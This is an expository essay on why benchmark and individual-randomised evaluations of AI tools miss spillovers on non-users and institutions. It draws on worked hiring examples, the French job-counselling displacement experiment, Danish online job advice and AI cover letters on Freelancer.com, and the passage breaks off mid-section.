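# Why user-level AI evaluations miss effects on surrounding institutions

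## What a user-level evaluation measures and what it assumes

A user-level evaluation scores an AI model on tasks or compares people who have the model with people who do not. It measures only the results of the model or the people tested. Most AI evaluations have this form. Developers publish them when they release a model, and governments and companies use them when deciding whether a tool is safe, useful or worth buying.

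AI tools also affect people who don't use them. An applicant whose chatbot writes a better cover letter may take an interview from someone who wrote their own. A court clerk has to deal with every filing, including those that people submit only because AI made them easy to write. Such an effect, on people or organisations that did not choose the tool, is called a spillover. Economists had already found spillovers in trials of job placement and cash transfers. A programme that helps the people who receive it in a trial can do much less, or much more, for a town where everyone receives it.

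### Benchmarks and trials of access

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The model does the tasks, a person or another model grades the output, and the score describes only the model. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), one of the more ambitious benchmarks, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes such an expert about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare unlabeled work from the expert and the model and say which they prefer. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

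*Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026) used GDPval to study the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy. An AI judge made the comparisons, and one of the tasks was to prepare a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. The score measures whether the judge prefers the model's statement to the accountant's. It does not measure what accountants can charge once every tour manager can produce such a statement, and adding more tasks would not change that. Patwardhan and colleagues also left work that requires communication between individuals out of GDPval. They had a decent reason for testing models in isolation, arguing that adoption rates and growth figures arrive late, while a capability test gives evidence before a tool has spread. But at that stage, nobody around the tool has had to respond to it yet.

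Companies also announce scores for a model alone when they launch it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Real users change what they ask for in response to a model, while a benchmark's tasks stay fixed. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) works through an example with two models that draft emails. The newer model matches the older one on routine requests and beats it on difficult ones. But its good first drafts encourage people to bring it harder requests, so its success rate over two rounds of live use is 81.1%, compared with 86.7% for the older model. A benchmark with a single set of prompts can therefore rank the newer model first while a live experiment ranks it second. Li allows each user to respond to the model in this way but assumes that users do not affect one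 another, and acknowledges in a footnote that this assumption fails if they learn from each other.

The other common form is the randomised trial of AI access, which studies people using the tool. Researchers give the tool to some participants at random, withhold it from the rest, and compare the results. In AI policy, such a trial is often called an uplift study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run these trials. The studies discussed in the interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Such trials usually measure effects on the person using the tool. For example, the trial in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) tested whether designers finish common work faster with an AI design tool than without one.

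A larger current example from medicine is *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which randomised access to a chatbot among patients of a large public hospital in China, over one month and more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Patients could describe their symptoms to the chatbot before they saw the doctor. Only 17% of those with access used it, but access still changed the average outcomes for the whole group. The share of visits that led to a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. The chatbot's advice was consistent with these changes. It attached warnings to most mentions of medicines and recommended testing without reservation 94.5% of the time.

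### Notation

Y(d, s) is the average outcome for people whose own access is d (1 with the tool, 0 without) when a share s of their group, called the group's saturation, has access. A group is a set of people who can affect one another, such as applicants for the same jobs or patients of the same doctor. Three differences between values of Y matter for understanding what a comparison like this can and cannot measure.

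- The direct effect, Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), is the gap between people with and without the tool in the same group at a given saturation.
- The spillover on non-users, Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0), is the change in the lot of people without the tool because others have it.
- The full-adoption effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), is the difference between a group in which everyone has the tool and the same group in which no one does.

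Simple algebra connects them:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, s)]

An ordinary trial estimates the first bracket on the right. The second bracket is the spillover on non-users, and the last is the effect on existing users as the tool spreads from a share s to everybody.

To read a trial's result as the full-adoption effect, a researcher has to assume that the last two brackets sum to zero. Researchers usually do this by assuming no interference, which means that a person's outcome depends only on their own access, so Y(d, s) is the same for every s. Statisticians treat this as part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA. An ordinary trial cannot test it because everyone in the data experiences the same saturation.

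The assumption is harmless for many questions. How much a chatbot helps a student understand a proof depends little on how many classmates have one, though its effect on the student's grade does depend on that if the teacher marks on a curve. Even where interference is strong, the direct effect is still the right figure for one person deciding whether to use the tool today, but not for a government, platform or developer deciding whether everybody should have it.

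Y does not include institutional outcomes, which belong to an organisation, a market or an agency, such as a court's backlog, a price level or the accuracy of an employer's hiring. Let Z(s) stand for an outcome of this kind. Z(s) has no d because a backlog has no individual user, and for the same reason it appears in no user's record.

### A hundred applicants for twenty jobs

Suppose 100 people compete for 20 jobs, and each applicant's chance is proportional to a weight. Everyone starts with a weight of 1 and a chance of 20%. A new writing tool then doubles the weight of anyone who uses it.

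If 10 of the 100 applicants use the AI tool, their weights double and the total becomes 10 × 2 + 90 × 1 = 110. A user's chance of getting one of the 20 jobs is then 20 × 2/110 = 36.4%, and everyone else's is 20 × 1/110 = 18.2%. A researcher who compares the two groups reports a gain of 18.2 points and adds, correctly, that users are twice as likely to get a job. If all 100 applicants use the tool, the weights add up to 200 and each applicant's chance is 20 × 2/200 = 20%. The gain is zero because there are still only 20 jobs.

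| Applicants with the tool | User's chance | Non-user's chance | Direct effect (points) | Spillover on non-users (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% | – | 0 |
| 3 | 38.8% | 19.4% | 19.4 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 36.4% | 18.2% | 18.2 | −1.8 |
| 50 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 13.3 | −6.7 |
| 99 | 20.1% | 10.1% | 10.1 | −9.9 |
| 100 | 20.0% | – | – | – |

With 10 users, the three brackets of the formula come to 18.2 − 1.8 − 16.4 = 0. Together, the 10 users expect 3.6 jobs instead of 2, and the extra 1.6 come from the other 90.

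The direct effect shrinks as the tool spreads, but it never falls below 10 percentage points. A researcher could repeat the trial at any stage of adoption and again find that the tool helps each applicant, given what the others are doing. Even the last applicant without the tool has a chance of about 10% and would double it by using the tool. If the tool costs $20 a month, all 100 applicants end up paying for a result they used to get for free.

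The example assumes that the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose instead that the tool raises its users' chances of being hired from 20% to 38.2% without lowering anyone else's, because employers fill posts that would have stayed empty. The trial with 10 users would show the same gap of 18.2 points, but the gap would now equal the effect of full adoption. Distinguishing the two cases requires a precise figure for applicants' chances before the tool arrived, which the gap between users and non-users does not provide.

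To see the effect on the employer, also suppose that half the applicants are strong and write letters with a weight of 2 unaided, while the weak half write letters with a weight of 1. Strong applicants then get 20 × 100/150 = 13.3 of the 20 jobs. If a tool raises every weak letter to the strong standard and doesn't improve the strong ones, the weights become equal and strong applicants get 10 jobs. The average applicant's chance of a job stays at 20%, but the share of jobs that go to strong applicants, which is a Z(s), falls from two thirds to a half. The employer could use the letter as a signal of ability when a good one was hard to write, but the tool made it easy.

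*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a trial close to this set-up. It covered 480,948 people who signed up to a large online labour market in June and July 2021. A random half got software that flagged errors in their profiles and suggested better wording. Employers were 8% more likely to hire them (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). The study also examined how the hires worked out for employers, which is rarer. If the software had hidden a useful signal, employers should have been disappointed in the people they hired, but their private ratings were 8.84 out of 10 for the treated group and 8.835 for the control group. This is evidence that this tool did not hide such a signal, though it only polished text that the jobseeker had already written.

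Van Inwegen and colleagues state that they "cannot speak to crowd-out effects" on displaced applicants. They expect these effects to be small, because newcomers to the platform compete with established workers, and perhaps even welcome, because newcomers find it so hard to get started. The first reason is more about who loses than how much they lose. If newcomers took jobs mainly from established workers, the control group of newcomers would lose little and the 8% would be a clean estimate of the direct effect, but the losses would fall on people outside the sample.

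### Four exclusions

User-level evaluations miss such losses because researchers usually sample only users and would-be users, record only those people's own results, treat few people, and stop before others have had time to adapt.

The labour-market trial illustrates the sampling problem because it included no established workers. The hospital trial illustrates what goes unrecorded. Chen and colleagues collected data on prescriptions, tests, spending, return visits and patients' satisfaction, and surveyed the doctors, but they did not collect data on the hospital's laboratory. If the effect held for every outpatient, visits with a test would rise from 23 in 100 to nearly 26, which is about 12% more work for whoever runs the tests. Whether patients would then wait longer for results is a question about Z(s).

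Chen and colleagues went further than most in testing for spillovers between patients. They first randomised doctors, so that some had no patients with access to the study's chatbot, and then randomised access among the remaining doctors' patients. They could then compare patients without access whose doctor also saw chatbot users with patients whose doctor did not. This difference is Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0), with one doctor's patients as the group. They found no difference and concluded that doctors had not changed their habits, "at least at the exposure rate in our experiment".

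Half of an exposed doctor's patients had access to the chatbot and 17% of those used it, so about one patient in twelve did. A doctor can treat so few patients as exceptions, but may well respond differently when most patients arrive with a chatbot's advice. The experiment did not measure that response. The comparison would also miss a queue at a shared laboratory, because patients of both sets of doctors would wait in it.

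Finally, user-level evaluations exclude effects that appear after they end. The hospital trial lasted a month, and the labour-market data end one month after the last jobseeker entered the experiment. Employers, doctors and competitors take longer than that to learn, and what they learn can undo or enlarge the effect. An employer who notices that every letter is now excellent will stop reading letters and set a test, and the doubled weight in the example will disappear. Economists use the term "general-equilibrium effect" for the change in outcomes after prices, wages, competitors and institutions have adjusted to widespread use. Even a trial that treated an entire town could miss this effect if it ended too early.

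### Why treating few people helps the estimate and hurts the forecast

Researchers sometimes cite low saturation as a reason not to worry about spillovers. The clearest case is *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed seven randomised experiments that a large cross-border online shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Shoppers who could question an AI chatbot before buying spent 16.3% more than shoppers who got an automatic reply that no one was available. AI-refined search queries raised sales by 2.9% and AI-written product descriptions by 2.1%. For marketing messages and the titles of Google advertisements, the effect on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fang and colleagues put the total gain from the four applications with positive estimates at roughly $5 per consumer per year.

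They name two ways the no-interference assumption could fail. Extra demand from treated shoppers could change other shoppers' search results, and shoppers could pass on what they had learned. They expect both effects to be minor because most of the experiments were short, the AI mostly worked in the background, and, by their rough calculation, treated purchasers made up less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers at the time.

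This is a sound defence of the estimate. When s is close to zero, Y(0, s) is close to Y(0, 0), so the control group approximates a world without the tool. In the hiring example, with 3 users among 100 applicants, each non-user loses only 0.6 of a point. But the measured gain with 3 users is 19.4 points, which is further from the full-adoption effect of zero than the 18.2 points measured with 10 users. Treating fewer people therefore reduces the distortion in the control group but makes the estimate a worse guide to what happens when everyone has the tool.

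These experiments can't show how much of the sales gain in online retail would survive full adoption. Some of the extra sales may be purchases that shoppers would otherwise have abandoned, and those could survive. Others may have been taken from rival shops. Fang and colleagues found no sign that treated shoppers bought less elsewhere on the same platform, but they could not check purchases from competitors. They list competitors' responses and general-equilibrium effects among the open questions, and write that adoption across the industry could intensify competition and offset the gains. Meanwhile, the platform went from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025.

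One of the seven experiments resembles the contest for 20 jobs. A chargeback is a buyer's demand to get money back through the payment provider, and sellers on the platform used to leave more than half of these disputes unanswered. In the experiment, an AI agent gathered the evidence and drafted the seller's defence, and the rate of successful defences rose by 15%. That rate doesn't measure the effect on buyers, who don't get a refund when the seller wins. It also leaves out the work of reading the defences, which would at least double in number if every seller answered every dispute.

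### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper from May 2026, proposes 33 guidelines for trials of AI access, on matters from sample size to data sharing. An appendix lists interference among the threats to validity and defines it as one participant's treatment affecting the outcomes of others. Its example is an employee who shares AI-generated templates with colleagues in the control group.

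In that example the trial understates the gain from the tool, which is the opposite of the error in the hiring case. Suppose everyone in an office used to write 10 reports a week. People with the tool now write 12, and colleagues who borrow their templates write 11. The trial shows a gain of 1 report, but if everyone had the tool and wrote 12, the gain would be 2.

None of the 33 guidelines calls for estimating spillovers or mentions spillover or interference by name. The closest is guideline 13, which covers tracking who actually used AI, because members of the control group can easily get access to it. Guideline 21, on harms, includes disruption of workflows, but the data are to be collected from the participants in the two arms. Elsewhere the paper recommends containing spillovers by monitoring use, preventing contamination, and matching the unit of randomisation to the groups within which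 people affect one another. An appendix table mentions "interference-aware estimands where applicable" (an estimand is the quantity a study sets out to estimate) but does not specify one.

Paskov and colleagues found the same attitude among practitioners. Their interviewees would monitor the control group, schedule the two groups at different times, hand out restricted laptops, block websites, or offer an amnesty to participants who admit to cheating. They also said that participants influence one another more as studies become longer and more realistic. The no-interference assumption is therefore least safe in the settings that most resemble ordinary use.

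Much of this advice is good, but it confuses two problems that need opposite treatment. Contamination occurs when a person who should have d = 0 secretly has d = 1. This is a fault in the experiment, and researchers are right to eliminate it. A spillover occurs when a person does have d = 0 but their outcome changes because of what others have. Spillovers will continue after the tool's release and will probably be larger, so a trial that suppresses them leaves out part of what a regulator or an employer wants to know.

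The paper's glossary defines the average treatment effect, the quantity that such trials most commonly target, as the expected difference between assigning everyone in a population to treatment and assigning everyone to control. This is the full-adoption effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), and a trial that randomises individuals within one group recovers it only if there is no interference. In the hiring example, the average treatment effect by this definition is zero, but even a flawless trial, with perfect compliance and no contamination, would measure an effect of 18.2 points. The paper also offers a template sentence for reporting results, with slots for the population, the access condition, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. The template has no slot for the share of people around the participants who had the tool, though it could easily include one.

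Randomising whole groups, one of the recommended remedies, can also measure the effect of full adoption. If researchers treat everyone in some groups and no one in others, and the groups do not compete with each other, the difference between them is the full-adoption effect for a group of that size, at least for as long as the study lasts. A trial across twenty separate towns, each with its own 100 applicants and 20 jobs, would show that the tool has zero effect on the number of applicants hired. But such a trial gives only the total effect, and a zero can mean either that the tool is useless or that it merely moves jobs from one applicant to another. To tell these apart, researchers need to vary the share of people treated across groups and leave some people within them untreated, as economists had already done with job seekers in France.

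## Job placement help in France: gains partly taken from other job seekers

In 2007 the French Ministry of Labour decided to try paying private agencies to find work for unemployed graduates. Most earlier studies of such counselling had found that people who got it were more likely to find a job than people who didn't. But those studies would have found the same thing if counselling only moved some people ahead of others for a fixed number of jobs, as the writing tool did for the 100 applicants in the earlier example. Economists call this displacement, and Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used the French programme to measure it in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* Their best estimate, which is rough, is that most of the apparent gain came at the expense of other job seekers.

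### The programme

The programme was open to people under 30 who had at least a two-year college degree and had been out of work or underemployed for six months in a row, or for 12 of the previous 18 months. A private agency gave each participant a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them at least once a week, look for suitable openings and keep track of their search. The programme also included workshops on CVs and interviews, much like those the public employment service already ran. This phase lasted six months. Participants who found a job then kept their caseworker for another six months, to help them stay in it or find a new one.

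The agencies earned between €1,600 and €2,100 for each complete success. They got 25% of the fee when someone enrolled, 40% when that person signed a contract for at least six months, and 35% if the person was still employed six months later. The cheapest way to earn the full fee was therefore to place people in fixed-term jobs that lasted just long enough to qualify.

Enrolment was voluntary, and only 43% of people who were out of work when offered the programme enrolled. The offer raised the average number of meetings with an adviser over eight months from 3.4 to about 4, and the share of people who got help with CVs or interviews from about 29% to about 40%. It had no clear effect on whether people got help finding specific openings. Crépon and colleagues suspect that the programme worked mainly by keeping people motivated to search.

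### Why the experiment needed two random draws

The experiment covered 235 local labour markets, each the territory of one public employment office, in ten regions that make up about half of France. The researchers sorted these markets into 47 groups of five, matched on size and population. Within each group, they randomly assigned one market to offer counselling to none of its eligible job seekers and the others to offer it to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Every month from September 2007 to October 2008, they randomly selected the assigned share of newly eligible job seekers in each market. The agencies could approach only those people.

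As in the hiring example, an ordinary trial in one town can't reveal displacement, because its untreated group has already lost jobs to the treated group. Measuring displacement requires a comparison with similar people in a town where nobody was offered help. Some earlier studies looked for such towns, but governments rarely choose towns at random, and a town with many participants may have had an unusual labour market to begin with. The first draw solves this problem by making the towns with and without the programme alike on average.

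The second draw leaves some people in the chosen towns untreated, because treating everyone there would have given only the total effect. Comparing these untreated people with people in the 47 towns without the programme gives the spillover on non-users, Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0).

These estimates depend on the towns being separate labour markets. They mostly were, since only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. Any competition across town borders would make the measured displacement too small, because job seekers in the comparison towns would have lost some jobs too.

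### The regression

The researchers surveyed people 8, 12, 16 and 20 months after the draw. The first survey reached 21,431 people, but 45% of them said they already had work at the time of the draw, because the unemployment register was out of date. The main analysis uses the other 11,806. Its broadest outcome, called a stable job here, is a permanent contract or a fixed-term contract of at least six months.

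The main regression is

y = α + β(Z × P) + δP + γX + error

where y is 1 if the person has a stable job and 0 otherwise. Z is 1 if the person got an offer, and P is 1 if anyone in their town did. X stands for background characteristics such as age, sex, education and time out of work, along with the group of five to which the town belongs. For two people with the same background, the predicted chances of a stable job differ only as follows:

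- α in a town without the programme
- α + δ for an untreated person in a town with it
- α + β + δ for a treated person

δ is the effect on untreated people of living in a town where others got offers. A negative δ means displacement. β is the gap between treated and untreated people in programme towns, which researchers running a conventional trial would report as the programme's effect. The sum β + δ is the gap between treated people and people in towns without the programme, which is the net effect of an offer.

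The regression pools all the programme towns across saturation levels. Treated people come disproportionately from high-saturation towns and untreated people from low-saturation ones, so β only approximates the direct effect at a typical saturation.

Vaccine researchers had already defined the same quantities. A vaccine trial can randomise communities first and then people within them. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes due to Infectious Disease Interventions* credits the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran with defining the effects such a trial can measure, in a 2008 paper. In their terms, β is the direct effect, δ the indirect effect and β + δ the total effect. They also defined an overall effect, which compares the average person in a treated community, vaccinated or not, with the average person in an untreated one. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that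 partial interference is the assumption that people affect others in their own group but not in other groups. With vaccines, the indirect effect is usually beneficial because vaccinated people infect fewer of their neighbours. Crépon and colleagues trace their own design to a 2003 experiment by Duflo and Saez on retirement saving.

### The result after eight months

In towns without the programme, 37.6% of people had a stable job after eight months. The estimates, with standard errors in brackets, are:

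- β = 2.5 percentage points (1.2)
- δ = −2.1 points (1.3)
- β + δ = 0.3 points (1.1), after rounding

A conventional trial in the programme towns would have produced the first line, a statistically significant gain of 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.9), and the programme would have counted as a success. But about five sixths of that gain arose because the untreated group did worse than it would have without the programme. With 37.6% as the base, about 35.5% of untreated people in programme towns had a stable job, compared with about 38% of treated people.

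The result looks a little better for fixed-term contracts of six months or more, the outcome that the agencies' fees rewarded most directly. The gap was 2.3 points (0.8), the loss to untreated people was 1.3 points (0.9), and the net effect was 1.0 point (0.8). Some of these contracts presumably replaced permanent ones.

These figures are for everyone who got an offer. Since 43% enrolled, a gap of 2.5 points among people with offers corresponds to a gap of 5.7 points among those who enrolled. Subtracting the displacement of 2.1 points leaves participants 3.6 points (2.2) more likely to have a stable job than they would have been in a town without the programme. People who turned the offer down got no help but faced the same extra competition as everyone else. Their losses cancel most of the participants' gains, so the average effect of an offer is close to zero. This calculation assumes that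 participants would have lost as much as others if they had not enrolled, which may be wrong if the keenest job seekers were the ones who enrolled.

Crépon and colleagues converted these estimates into numbers of jobs. For every 1,000 participants, 57 more had a stable job than expected from a comparison within their own towns, or 36 more than expected from a comparison with towns outside the programme. But the same towns had about 2,300 eligible people who did not take part, and a loss of 2.1 percentage points among them is 48 jobs. Subtracting those 48 jobs from the gain of 36 gives a net loss of 12.

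The programme cost €585 more per person than the usual service. Because of displacement, spending €100,000 on it would have produced no extra jobs. Without displacement, the same amount would have produced 9.7 extra jobs, at about €10,000 for each job found some four months sooner.

### How much the displacement estimate can support

The 95% confidence interval for δ runs from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of 0.4. The estimated loss is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A conventional trial would have overstated the programme's effect only if δ is negative, so the full-sample evidence of overstatement is no stronger than the evidence of a loss. The net effect is just as uncertain, with an interval from −1.9 to 2.5 points, the top of which equals the conventional estimate. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the programme had any net effect,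 and it would be unsafe to assume that the 2.5 points were a net gain.

The number of jobs gained or lost is even less certain. The paper's standard errors imply an interval from roughly 80 jobs lost to 55 gained per 1,000 participants, and Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the negative figure seriously.

There is another reason to doubt the estimated loss of 2.1 points. If the number of jobs were fixed and eligible graduates competed only with each other, the participants' total gains would equal the others' total losses. A gap of 5.7 points between 1,000 participants and 2,300 others would then imply a loss of 57/3,300, or 1.7 points, for each of the others. Reshuffling jobs could not produce a loss of 2.1 points, so unless the programme destroyed jobs, the true loss to eligible non-participants was probably smaller.

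It would be smaller still if graduates also competed with other young people. On average, people with a two-year degree made up only 19% of job seekers under 30 in the occupations concerned. Even in the "100%" towns, where every eligible person got an offer, fewer than one young job seeker in ten was in the programme. Any displacement would therefore be spread thinly over many people, most of them outside the study. The researchers had no usable data on those people, so the experiment, like an ordinary trial, could not measure the effects on them.

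The results at each level of saturation are too noisy to support firm conclusions. The table gives effects on stable employment in percentage points, with standard errors where the paper reports them.

| Eligible people with an offer | Untreated people compared with towns without the programme | Treated compared with untreated in the same towns | Treated compared with towns without the programme |
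|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.2 (1.5) | 2.4 (2.1) | 1.2 |
| 50% | −2.6 (1.8) | −0.5 (2.2) | −3.1 |
| 75% | −3.9 (2.5) | 3.9 (2.8) | 0.0 |
| 100% | – | – | 2.0 (1.4) |

The loss to untreated people grows steadily with saturation, as we would expect from displacement. But none of the three losses is individually significant, and we can't reject the hypothesis that they are all equal (p = 0.51). The last column has no pattern. The figure for the towns at 100% is the experiment's closest estimate of a full-adoption effect, and at 2.0 points it is much better than the pooled net effect of 0.3. A defender of the programme could reasonably cite it, but with a standard error of 1.4 it is also compatible with zero.

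### Where displacement was largest, and how long it lasted

In standard models of the labour market, employers respond to more active job seekers by opening more posts, so nobody loses. Crépon and colleagues instead used a model in which each extra worker is worth less to the firm than the last, because something else, such as management or equipment, is in short supply. Firms then create some new posts but not enough for everyone, so job seekers who get help partly displace those who don't. Displacement is worse when demand for workers is weak, because firms will hire few people however hard anyone searches.

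The researchers tested this on people in areas where unemployment was already above the median who became eligible between April and July 2008, and so were looking for work as the recession began. The table compares this group with everyone else and gives the other main breakdowns. All figures are for stable jobs, in percentage points.

| Group | Treated compared with untreated (β) | Effect on untreated (δ) | Net effect (β + δ) |
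|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labour markets | 6.6 (2.3) | −7.7 (3.0) | −1.1 |
| All other markets | 1.5 (1.3) | −0.9 (1.4) | 0.6 |
| Men | 3.7 (1.8) | −4.3 (2.0) | −0.6 (1.8) |
| Women | 1.9 (1.4) | −1.0 (1.8) | 0.9 (1.6) |
| Two years of higher education or less | 4.2 (1.6) | −4.4 (1.7) | −0.1 (1.5) |
| More than two years | 0.6 (1.6) | 0.1 (1.9) | 0.8 (1.6) |
| Everyone, after 12 months | 1.0 (1.2) | −0.1 (1.4) | 0.9 (1.2) |
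| Everyone, after 20 months | −1.4 (1.2) | −0.4 (1.3) | −1.8 (1.1) |

The paper's best evidence of displacement comes from weak markets. The theory predicted the loss there, which is significant at the 5% level, and the difference from other markets is borderline significant (p = 0.05). A conventional trial would also have been most misleading in these markets. An evaluator comparing treated with untreated people would have concluded that counselling works several times better in a recession, but these estimates suggest it did not raise overall employment in weak markets.

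The results only partly supported another prediction, that displacement among graduates should be larger in occupations where they compete mainly with other graduates. For fixed-term contracts, displacement in those occupations was 4.0 points (2.1), about three times as large as in the full sample, but for stable jobs in general it was only 0.5 points (2.3).

The difference in displacement between all men and all women is 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so it may be due to chance. It surprised the researchers, who had no firm explanation for it. The difference came entirely from people with more than two years of higher education. Among them, men had a gap of 4.4 points (2.7) and a loss of 6.3 (3.1), while neither estimate for women differed significantly from zero. Among the less educated, both sexes showed gains and losses of similar size. Part of the reason may be that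 men and women were looking for different jobs. When the researchers reweighted the highly educated men to match the jobs that women were looking for, the loss in stable jobs shrank to 0.4 points (4.0).

The larger gaps in the table tend to come with larger losses. Displacement would produce this pattern, but part of it is automatic because both estimates use the same untreated people. If those people do badly by chance, β goes up and δ goes down.

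By 12 months, both the programme's effect on stable employment and the loss to untreated people had disappeared. The share of untreated people who had found stable jobs rose from 45% by 12 months to 58% by 20 months. Counselling most likely got some people into work a little sooner and made others wait a little longer. The later surveys showed no sign that a first temporary contract led to a lasting career, as supporters of such programmes had hoped it would.

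### Online job advice in Denmark

Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) applied the same design to a digital tool in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*. Their experiment covered all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark on 17 March 2019. Recipients have to log in to the public job platform at least once a week, and the researchers varied what they saw on its main page. Some people saw the number of vacancies near them in the occupations they had listed. Others saw up to three alternative occupations, which an algorithm chose from the moves that unemployed people with similar profiles had made. A third group saw both, and the control group saw only general information about the site.

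In ten of Denmark's 98 municipalities, no job seekers got the advice. In 44 others, 60% got some form of it, and in the remaining 44, 90% did. Because people look for work across municipal borders, Altmann and colleagues measured each person's exposure as the share of job seekers who got advice in that person's own municipality and the neighboring ones combined. They then followed everyone's hours and earnings in official registers for a year.

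In a simple comparison of treated and untreated people, vacancy information raised hours worked over the year by 2.2%, and neither the recommendations nor the combination had a significant effect. But the effects depended on the share of local job seekers who were treated. Where fewer than half were treated, people with recommendations worked 76 hours more (standard error 18) than the control group, and people with vacancy information worked 73 hours more (standard error 16), an increase of about 9.5% in each case. Earnings rose by 8.5% to 8.7%. Where more than three quarters were treated, the advantage disappeared, and people with recommendations worked about 13 hours less than the control group.

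The estimated losses in France fell on people without the programme, whereas in Denmark they fell on other people who got the advice. The Danish control group did no worse as treatment spread, and perhaps slightly better. Job application records suggest why. People with similar profiles got similar recommendations, so they crowded into the same occupations once most of them had the tool. When there were few users, they applied where there were fewer applicants per vacancy, but this advantage disappeared as their numbers grew. The control group may also have benefited when treated people looked elsewhere.

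The French losses belong to the second bracket of the formula in the previous section, the spillover on non-users, and the Danish losses belong to the third, the change in users' own results as the tool spreads. A small conventional trial of the Danish advice would have had a sound control group but would still have overestimated the gains from a national launch.

The size of the Danish gains calls for some caution. The recommendations raised the share of applications going to recommended occupations by only 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5%, a small change in behaviour to produce 9% more earnings. The low-exposure estimates also depend on few places. Every municipality in the programme treated at least 60% of its job seekers, so local exposure could fall below half only near one of the ten that treated nobody. However, Altmann and colleagues checked people who had been unemployed a year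 before the experiment and found no significant relation between those people's outcomes and the exposure later assigned to their area. This makes it less likely that the low-exposure areas were simply better places to look for work.

Job recommendations need not cause this kind of crowding. In another large French experiment, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2022), in *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, estimated that sending some job seekers outside their usual market reduced competition where there were too many applicants by more than it added competition elsewhere, so more people found jobs overall. A later account of the work, *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, reports about 800,000 job seekers and a 1% increase in job finding, for short-term contracts. That system matched people to 40,000 establishments so as to maximise total expected employment,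 an objective that favours spreading applicants out. The Danish algorithm used one person's profile at a time and did not account for how many others were getting the same advice.

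## AI-written cover letters on Freelancer.com: applicants gain while employers lose information

The French and Danish programmes helped people look for work but didn't change how employers judged them. An AI tool that writes job applications may win its users interviews that would otherwise have gone to other applicants, as job counselling probably did in France, but it may also make every application less useful to the employer reading it. Freelancer.com, a large website where people hire others for short remote jobs, launched such a tool on 19 April 2023. Two teams of economists have studied its effects using the platform's own records. Both found that cover letters became a much weaker guide to whom to hire, but they differ on how much this harmed the market.

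### Why a costly letter is informative

A signal is something that takes effort or money to produce and that others use to infer ability or seriousness. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973. An employer who can't observe ability directly can still learn about it from a cover letter, even for a job that involves no writing, as long as good applicants find good letters easier to write.

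A signal can distinguish between people only if it is harder for some of them to send than for others. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell and Fradkin talk with the economist Bo Cowgill about a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The tribe has no use for the dead lion, but the test works because killing one is much harder for the weak than for the strong, and it stops working once everyone has a gun.

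Suppose a tailored letter is worth $3 to an applicant, and writing one takes $1 of a capable programmer's time or $5 of a weak one's. Only capable programmers will write them, so an employer can infer that anyone who sends one is capable. Now suppose that half of all applicants are capable, and that a free AI tool leads one in five of the weak ones to send tailored letters too. The share of tailored letters that come from capable people falls from 100% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If all the weak applicants use the tool, it falls to 50%, the same as the share of capable people among all applicants, so the employer learns nothing from receiving a tailored letter.

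Employers can't tell which letters came from the tool, so they apply the discount to all of them, including those that capable people still write by hand. Comparing users with non-users doesn't reveal this spillover on non-users, because the same discount applies to both groups' letters and cancels out in the subtraction.

### What access to the tool did for applicants

Workers on Freelancer.com apply for a job by naming a price and writing a short letter. The platform ranks the applications by a score based on each worker's past reviews. Employers can then open a private chat with the applicants who interest them, which counts as a callback, and hire one of them or nobody. The new tool generated a tailored letter from the job post with one click. Only workers on membership plans of $8.95 a month or more could use it, at no extra charge. Employers couldn't see which plan a worker had or whether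 a letter came from the tool.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyses more than 5 million cover letters sent from January to September 2023 for about 107,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Workers with access to Freelancer.com's AI cover-letter tool sent 84.9% of these applications. Once the tool was available, 62% of those workers tried it, and it wrote about 17% of all letters. Workers submitted more than three quarters of the AI-assisted letters within a minute of clicking on the tool.

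To estimate the benefit to applicants, Cui and colleagues compared the change in callbacks among workers with access to the tool with the change among workers without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start with different success rates but assumes that those rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. That assumption was doubtful in spring 2023, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool's launch and paying members may have used GPT-4 more than others. Cui and colleagues therefore allowed for the possibility that GPT-4 affected the groups differently, but assumed that the difference had stopped changing within a month.

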